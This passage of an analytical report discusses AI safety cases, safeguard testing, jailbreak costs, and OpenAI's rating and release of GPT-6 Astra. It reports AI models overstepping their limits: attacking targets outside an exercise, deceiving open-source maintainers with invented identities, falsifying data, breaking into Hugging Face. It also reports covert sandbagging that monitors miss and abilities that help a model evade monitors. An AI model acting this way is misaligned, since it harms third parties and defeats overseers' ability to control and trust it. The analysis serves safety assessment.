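The restrictions and the rebuilding lower the residual risk, but the inherent rating stays high while the bank still uses the model to make decisions on a C$2 billion portfolio. Better data could lower the inherent rating, since data reliability is one of its factors, but here the size of the portfolio outweighs data reliability. The inherent rating falls only after the bank cuts the model's exposure by 98%.

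### Models from outside suppliers

If the bank had bought the model, the supplier might have kept the code and the training data secret. The bank could still have run the back-test, which needs only predictions and outcomes. But it could not have learned that the training data included few self-employed people, so it would have found the error only if it had thought to test that group separately.

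In 2011 the US agencies told banks to obtain evidence from suppliers about a product's design, test results and limitations. If a supplier withheld details of how the product worked, the bank was to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the product with other models. The agencies also told banks to track the product's results with their own customers and plan for losing the supplier. They warned that agreement between two models can give false comfort. For example, two credit models trained on similar data may both underestimate the risk of the same borrowers.

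Financial firms asked OSFI for more lenient treatment of models bought from suppliers, and OSFI mostly refused. It expects each institution to obtain enough documentation, even for "black box" models or when suppliers are unwilling to share documents. It also rejected a grace period that would have let institutions deploy suppliers' updates before validating them, although a bank may allow limited, specific uses before validation is complete. When a supplier's product depends on another company's model, the review should cover that model as an input. Institutions in Singapore also remain accountable for AI that others develop or operate for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

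These answers make the bank responsible without giving it any right to inspect the supplier's work. A large bank may be able to make access a condition of purchase, but a small one buying a popular language model probably cannot. If every suitable supplier withholds the same information, the small bank must either accept the gap or do without a model. Banks that buy the same model are also exposed to the same flaws, but each validates only its own use of it.

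### Evidence on results

There is little public evidence on how well validation has worked. Neither version of the US guidance, nor OSFI's guideline, gives figures on how many errors validators find, how often banks restrict a model because of them, or what losses this prevents. The US agencies attributed their 2026 revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but published no data that would show whether annual reviews had been worth their cost.

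SR 11-7 did suggest one indicator, a pattern of cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or its use. Banks should be able to count such cases from their validation reports, but the number would be hard to interpret, because a bank with few changes may have good models or validators who seldom object.

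## Turning safeguard tests into a risk estimate

An AI developer lacks the record of outcomes that a bank has, so it must estimate the residual risk of catastrophic misuse from tests of its safeguards and assumptions about who might attack them. A safety case is one way to organize the test results and assumptions into an argument that others can check.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts for AI the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a chatbot with filters therefore does not cover the same model without them. The developer builds the case by dividing a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each.

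A developer can argue either that a model cannot help an attacker enough to matter (an inability case) or that it could, but safeguards keep the risk of misuse tolerable (a control case). Once the model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer needs a control case.

### The structure of the argument

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote a control case for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The hypothetical developer's AI assistant runs on the developer's servers and, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

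The main claim is that the guarded assistant does not add more than a stated amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year. This amount is the risk tolerance. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could exceed the tolerance only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
- The risk through that route stays below the tolerance if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures.
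- The safeguards will remain in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The middle claim takes the most work to support. The developer must show, among other things, that its test requests resemble those of real attackers, that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the product, and that the model behaves the same way in both. In five places, including the claim that the inputs to the risk calculation are cautious, the outline's only evidence is expert assessment, and an outside reviewer would do well to start with those.

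### Measuring the effort to get past safeguards

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. They keep the requests from the team building the safeguards, which could otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Testers then try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to the requests. Some testers are contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, and others are members of the public who are paid for each success. Both groups are outsiders, but the developer selects and pays them.

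Each answer gets a score between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. It then combines and extrapolates these curves.

Account bans should be tested separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester works for 40 hours and would have lost five accounts, and each replacement takes eight hours, the total is 80 hours.

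The Frontier Model Forum sees value in testing controls both individually and in combination. Individual tests locate a weak component early and precisely, while combined tests can expose faults that arise between components that work well in isolation. The example case combines every safeguard except bans in one test, which would reveal correlated failures among them. Its separate ban test could still miss an interaction, for instance if a user can prepare dozens of accounts in advance with little more effort than preparing one.

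The example follows the five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim.

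Under the principles, third parties have a larger role than in the example. They should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The developer still makes the decision, but the institute also sees value in showing third parties the final justification and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

### From effort to expected harm

The safeguard tests supply only one of the seven inputs to the risk calculation.

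| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts a year | Expert estimate |
| *D* | Damage per successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| *f*(*t*) | Distribution of the time attackers will spend | Expert estimate |
| *p*none(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no assistant | Expert estimate |
| *p*pre(*t*) | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
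| *Q* | Harmful requests per unit of time with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Time needed to evade safeguards for *r* requests | Safeguard tests |

The expected harm in a year is *R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers willing to spend different amounts of time. The developer calculates *R* once with no assistant and once with the guarded assistant. The difference is the "uplift", the harm the assistant adds, which the developer compares with the tolerance.

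The guarded assistant's success curve, *p*post, comes from the unguarded one:

*p*post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*pre(*r*/*Q*)

Without safeguards, making *r* requests takes *r*/*Q* of an attacker's time. With safeguards, the same progress takes *E*(*r*) longer. In this model, safeguards reduce harm by slowing attackers down and causing some to give up, but they never make an attack impossible.

### Which inputs matter most

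An invented example shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose 64 novices a year start an attempt, and half of those still trying give up every two months. The attack takes 12 months without an assistant and four months with an assistant that has no safeguards, and one in ten of those who last long enough succeeds. Testers find that evading the safeguards adds four months.

Without the assistant, one attacker a year persists for the full 12 months, which gives an expected 0.1 successes a year. With an unguarded assistant, 16 attackers persist for four months, giving 1.6 successes. With the guarded assistant, four persist for eight months, giving 0.4. The guarded assistant therefore adds 0.3 successes a year compared with no assistant, which is within tolerance if we set the limit at 0.5.

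| Change to the example | Successes a year, no assistant | Successes a year, guarded assistant | Uplift | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Twice as many attempts | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| Evasion adds two months, not four | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | No |
| Half give up every four months, not two | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | No |
| Evasion takes no time | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | No |

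Doubling the number of attempts doubles the uplift, and doubling the damage per success would double the expected harm. Errors about time change the estimate more, because the number of attackers who persist falls exponentially with time. Of the inputs changed by a factor of two, attackers' patience affects the estimate most, and safeguard tests provide no information about it.

The Forum mentions this kind of sensitivity analysis as a way to find the factors that most affect residual risk. A validator could check how much each input would have to change before the rating changed. In the example, changing any one input by a factor of two is enough, and few experts would claim to know the number of would-be attackers that accurately.

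### Updating the estimate after release

The developer in the example releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the tolerance, and keeps testing the safeguards after release. Testers may spend months looking for weaknesses, follow social media for new methods and buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. If their results suggest that the risk will exceed the tolerance, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

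The main worry is a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing safeguards that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues simulate one appearing suddenly, after which the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. The estimated risk rises past the tolerance three months later. On these assumptions, a developer that responds within a month has two months to spare.

The delay occurs because novices in the simulation take a long time to finish an attack. Those who have already started speed up, but they keep only the share of the work they have completed. A novice halfway through an eight-month attempt would then be halfway through a four-month one, with two months left instead of four.

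Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. They accept that it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts, although a widely publicised one might well attract more people.

The paper also assumes that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. But an attacker who expects the developer to fix a weakness has a reason to ask for everything at once, and a fix a month later would not take back the answers. The paper recommends a cautiously high figure for daily requests, which helps only if it allows for a burst of requests like this.

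### How long expert testers have needed

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, though the effort needed has varied greatly. Between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the time its experts took to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose about fortyfold. The institute's red-team lead gave further times in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a later test of an OpenAI chatbot.

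FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures cost instead of time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models. They estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Source | System and type of misuse | Effort to defeat safeguards |
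|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Earlier system, biological | 10 minutes |
| AI Security Institute | System released six months later, biological | Over 7 hours |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| The Star | OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026, hacking | About 6 hours |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Grok 4.5, all domains tested | $58 |
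| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

These figures do not form a single trend. The seven-hour and six-hour results concern different kinds of misuse, and the institute found other categories much easier to attack than biology. It also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and the strength of its safeguards, which depended mostly on how much effort companies put into them. A validator therefore cannot apply a result from one company, or one kind of misuse, to another.

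The seven-hour figure also cannot go straight into the risk calculation, because it is only the time to a first universal jailbreak, and *E*(*r*) must cover every request in an attack. For an attacker as quick as the institute's experts, a jailbreak that kept working would add about one working day to the four-month attack in the invented example, and the uplift would remain close to 1.5. If the developer patched each new jailbreak overnight, the attacker would need another day of searching for each day of useful work. The attack would then take eight months, and the uplift would fall to 0.3. The same test result supports either rating, depending on how quickly the developer notices and repairs a weakness.

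A novice would probably need much longer than an expert, as the institute points out, and might not get accurate answers even from a model that complied. The calculation depends heavily on how much longer a novice would need, which is uncertain.

Developers also publish how much effort they put into testing. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This shows how hard the company looked, but estimating residual risk requires knowing what it found and how much effort an attacker would need to find the same thing.

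### Objections to the method

The attacker numbers are guesses. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none and that developers can choose cautious values, but they warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several approaches, and developers would need to adapt it to their own threats and tolerances.

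This defence is reasonable if a developer uses the model to find out which assumptions matter. It is weaker if the developer relies on the final number to justify a release, since the developer chooses the experts and benefits from a low estimate. Publishing the inputs would at least let outsiders substitute their own.

Testers may also be weaker than real attackers. To try to prevent this, testers in the example get at least as much access and information as a novice would have, and they earn bonuses for success. Contractors can't hold shares in the company, and those who perform poorly are replaced. These are good conditions for any outside test. But the comparison is only with novices, so the case offers no assurance about a skilled group or a government. In FAR.AI's results, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

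An outside evaluation may not cover safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, examined GPT-5.5 for OpenAI with the biological content filters switched off, which is a sensible way to measure capability. It did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, and said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards. OpenAI separately invited selected researchers to look for a universal jailbreak after release.

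### When one bypass changes the rating

Even a sound risk estimate can become obsolete in a day if someone shares a new bypass. A bypass can also affect a product quickly. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

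According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The repair took less than the month allowed in the example safety case, but nobody outside the company could use the model in the meantime.

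If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass added almost no uplift, and the calculation would have left the risk rating unchanged. But the comparison depends on what other companies have already released. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could each argue that its model adds nothing because attackers can use the other one. Each would be right about its own model, even if the two together made attacks much easier.

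People may also disagree about whether a bypass has occurred. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have defeated the safeguards and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. The company has since proposed a severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic would score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise if the formula understates the danger but may not lower.

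A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores, so the choice of tools to compare it with can still decide the rating. The draft scale ranks bypasses but does not estimate the harm to expect from them, so a developer would still need a risk model to decide whether a level 3 bypass pushed a product past its risk tolerance.

Developers can't estimate risk this way unless they hear about new bypass methods. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report these methods. A bypass that a researcher doesn't report is missing from the developer's estimate, even if attackers find it independently.

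### Later models of misuse risk

The example safety case assumes that an assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, separates several other effects in a later paper, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. The paper describes nine cyberattack scenarios, chosen with the help of four security experts. In each, expected annual harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. A validator can then ask whether AI brings in new attackers or lets existing ones attack more often, which may call for different controls.

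*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out the method in more detail. The researchers estimate each risk without AI, then use benchmark results to judge how AI changes the individual factors. They link the factors in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, and draw samples from it to show the range of possible results. They also examine how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty, and compare estimates from human experts with those from language models. The benchmarks measure what a model can do, so a developer would still need safeguard tests to estimate residual risk.

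Estimates from other risk models depend heavily on the assumed severity of a rare event. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case where AI helps many more science graduates make a pathogen and plan an attack. The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If an epidemic killed a tenth as many people, the added expected deaths would also be a tenth as high, even with the same AI model and safeguards.

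GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed security experts and skilled forecasters about self-spreading malicious software. Their median estimates of expected annual damage were two to five times higher if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite methods than if it did not. The top of that range is 2.5 times the bottom, and in the invented example a factor of two was enough to change the rating.

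## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its Critical cyber rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its highest rating for dangerous ability in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI did not publish the kind of expected-harm estimate that the example safety case calls for, and relied instead on its own finding that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It made both the rating and the finding under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most dangerous abilities of its models. The first version of that policy allowed safeguards to lower a model's rating, but the current version does not.

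### How the rule changed

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) limited the release and further development of models according to their risk level. Staff scored each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after mitigation. The company could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. A safeguard that lowered a model's test results could therefore lower its risk level.

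The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the post-mitigation score. In the change log, OpenAI described re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model as a "flawed approach". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, illustrates the flaw. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of practical know-how for making biological weapons, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score was 90%. The 63% score reflects Astra's reluctance to answer, and the model might perform closer to 90% for an attacker who got past the refusals.

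| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI rates | Risk before and after mitigation | Capability |
| Scale | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Effect of safeguards on the rating | Can lower it | None |
| Condition for release | Post-mitigation score of medium or below | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Strictest rule | No further development if the post-mitigation score is critical | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

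A model rated High can make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one rated Critical could open a route with no precedent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI attached no probability to "sufficiently", so the judgement on residual risk is a yes or no with no stated tolerance.

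Fortune (2025) reported that the changes split safety and security experts. It highlighted a clause under which OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it announced Astra's release.

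### The Safeguards Report

OpenAI's staff prepare two reports on a model with dangerous abilities. The Capabilities Report presents the test results that support the rating. The Safeguards Report covers:

- the ways in which severe harm could come about, each matched with safeguards
- evidence of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of the information

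The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The chief executive or a designee then decides and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has limited independence by the standards that bank supervisors apply to validators. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. Outside experts have no guaranteed role. OpenAI brings in third parties to test capabilities or safeguards if it decides that a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. The advisory group may also ask for independent opinions.

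### From "cannot rule out" to release

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is to devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. The test is the same in the 2025 text and OpenAI's 2026 statements, except that the 2025 text refers to a "tool-augmented model" and the 2026 statements to "the model".

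On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It moved testing into isolated environments, encrypted the model's weights and restricted access to them, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Astra was one reason for the slowdown. Another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a hacking test with production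 safeguards off. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated the model Critical and announced in the same post, *Path to Astra* (2026), that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, was to reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

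It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. The framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The 2025 framework lists detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said its safeguards had to stop attackers from using the model and contain the model if it acted without authorization, but gave no measure of success for either. OpenAI may have a fuller internal standard.

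In 2025 OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In May 2026 it published a companion document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The document left the framework in place as "the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI announced a revision only on 18 August, when Astra was already close to the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI continued the work after Astra's release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it was still drafting the rules for that documentation.

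Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had always intended to act if capabilities outpaced safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* was more critical, stressing that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all use of Astra with software tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

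### Evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Some of that score may reflect memory of known flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from its training and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

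The evidence that most closely matched the wording of the Critical test came from Astra's long, unaided attempts to attack real products. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, although the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

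The outside evidence available at release was weaker. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

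Irregular's results alone could have supported a High rating. OpenAI based its Critical rating on its own experiments, which outsiders cannot repeat because the company withheld the products' names to protect their users. The experiments also involved only two products, which is rather few to establish an ability against "many" systems. But a Critical rating brought OpenAI delay, cost and restrictions on its product, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's abilities. It did have an incentive to overstate how well its safeguards worked.

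### The safeguards and their results

Astra has several layers of safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and to refuse a wider range of them from accounts that look risky. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a pattern associated with harmful content, the system pauses the output while a second check determines whether to block it. Every conversation also passes through a fast filter for dangerous topics, which sends anything suspicious to a slower model that checks it against OpenAI's policy. Repeated warnings about an account can lead to restrictions or a ban.

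A separate monitor looks for misconduct by Astra itself, such as deleting files or copying passwords without permission. It reviews Astra's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning Astra writes before acting), and can pause or end the task.

| Safeguard | Result OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Refused 91.5% of adversarial cyber prompts; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
| All misuse safeguards together | Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench |
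| Restricted access | Completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue |
| Alignment training | 34 flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 simulated coding tasks; 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Misconduct monitor | Astra sometimes avoided the highest-priority alert when told to commit sabotage secretly |

The first row overstates Astra's improvement over earlier GPT models, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check whether Astra had only learned the style of its training attacks. That is a sensible precaution, but an average over prompts still gives little idea of what a persistent attacker can do. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight tries would give a roughly even chance of getting past the refusals. OpenAI also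 ran a harder test, in which the model fails if any one of several attacks succeeds, and reported that Astra improved on earlier models there too.

These refusal figures are for the model without its outer layers. For biology, OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. It did not publish what share of the attacks that got past one layer also got past the next, so outsiders cannot tell how far it succeeded.

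OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and the company added defences against them. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find. It did not publish how long its testers took to find one. The 2025 framework lists measures OpenAI could use, including success for a given amount of resources and the time taken to fix a new jailbreak. Publishing either would have helped outsiders estimate residual risk.

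The monitor for misconduct also does not cover Chat Completions, one of the interfaces that outside developers use, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the conversation. Elsewhere it runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

OpenAI's most worrying results concern Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitor reads. When researchers told Astra to deliberately fail a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that also see actions are much better at catching conspicuous misconduct, and one caught every attack on a decoy server. But a deliberately wrong answer looks much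 like an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its behavioural tests showed that the model was more obedient than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In very hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked off-limits infrastructure in 55% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that finding no failures in these tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

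### Who tested the safeguards

Several outside organisations examined Astra before release, but few of them tested the controls on cyber misuse.

| Outside body | Subject | Type of test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking | Capability | Solved 86 of 226 challenges |
| Four unnamed red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks | Safeguards | Found none that met OpenAI's criteria |
| SecureBio | Biology | Capability and safeguards | Safeguarded model refused 82.9% of harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of benign ones |
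| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in content the model reads | Safeguards | 8.5% attack success within 15 attempts; 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Conduct | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Unsanctioned attacks, sabotage and traits that affect monitoring | Conduct and capability | Mixed |

Almost all the outside evidence that the cyber safeguards withstand deliberate attack therefore comes from four firms that OpenAI chose but did not name. OpenAI showed them which layer had blocked each attempt, so they could find weak points more easily than an ordinary attacker could. They combined human testers with automated methods, and some of the firms had worked on earlier models.

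Their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is hard to interpret. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked prohibited behaviour and left the model capable enough to do well on ExploitBench. This reasonably excludes jailbreaks that produce useless answers, but one that made Astra somewhat less capable could still help an attacker. OpenAI also did not publish the number of attempts or hours of testing. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

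Apollo Research found a low rate of misbehaviour in Astra but did not regard it as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo had three days for testing, and at one setting Astra mentioned in 41% of samples that it might be undergoing a test.

AISI came closest to independently checking the misconduct monitor. It found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor. AISI did not test whether Astra does so, and it did not have time for tests in which the model acts over many steps.

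### The UK institute's two studies

In a study that OpenAI summarized in the system card, AISI tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment. AISI placed the model in hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the network and its users, so Astra could not reach any real system.

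When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers and made useful contributions to win their trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.4%). Clearer instructions greatly reduced these attacks, but a developer cannot count on every customer to write them.

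In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to produce such attacks, Astra's reasoning always addressed what the exercise permitted, so Astra did not act out of ignorance of the rules. It often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

The main objection to this study is that Astra frequently suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes spotted genuine errors in it. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated. AISI could not determine whether this was the case and began follow-up experiments. It noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case in its own testing in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action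 against real people and organisations.

In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sarah Gooding of the security firm Socket finds something "unintentionally comical" in OpenAI's favorable comparison of Astra with the previous model, and points to the scope violations and monitoring gaps that independent tests revealed. OpenAI's figures support its claim that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't show whether it behaves well enough for a model that can break into hardened systems.

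AISI's second study, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), appeared on 1 December and also covered a newer version of the model. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers analysed likely threats, put the design through a security review and did not deliberately include a way in. An attacker therefore had to find a real weakness, whereas many hacking tests contain a planted one.

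AISI tested whether both Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol could each find and exploit a way into the network on their own. In a blog post, AISI reported that both Astra models succeeded and described the test, Zero Energy, as its hardest of this kind so far. The result gives the Critical rating stronger outside support than Irregular's tests did in September, although a single simulated network is a narrow test.

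Zero Energy shows what an attacker might gain by getting past Astra's cyber safeguards. It provides no evidence on whether those safeguards work, because AISI switched them off. Astra broke into a network with no planted weakness, but this does not show that its safeguards failed. The simulated exercises tested the model's conduct, and AISI reported no finding on whether OpenAI's monitor would have stopped the attacks.

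### What OpenAI re-rated

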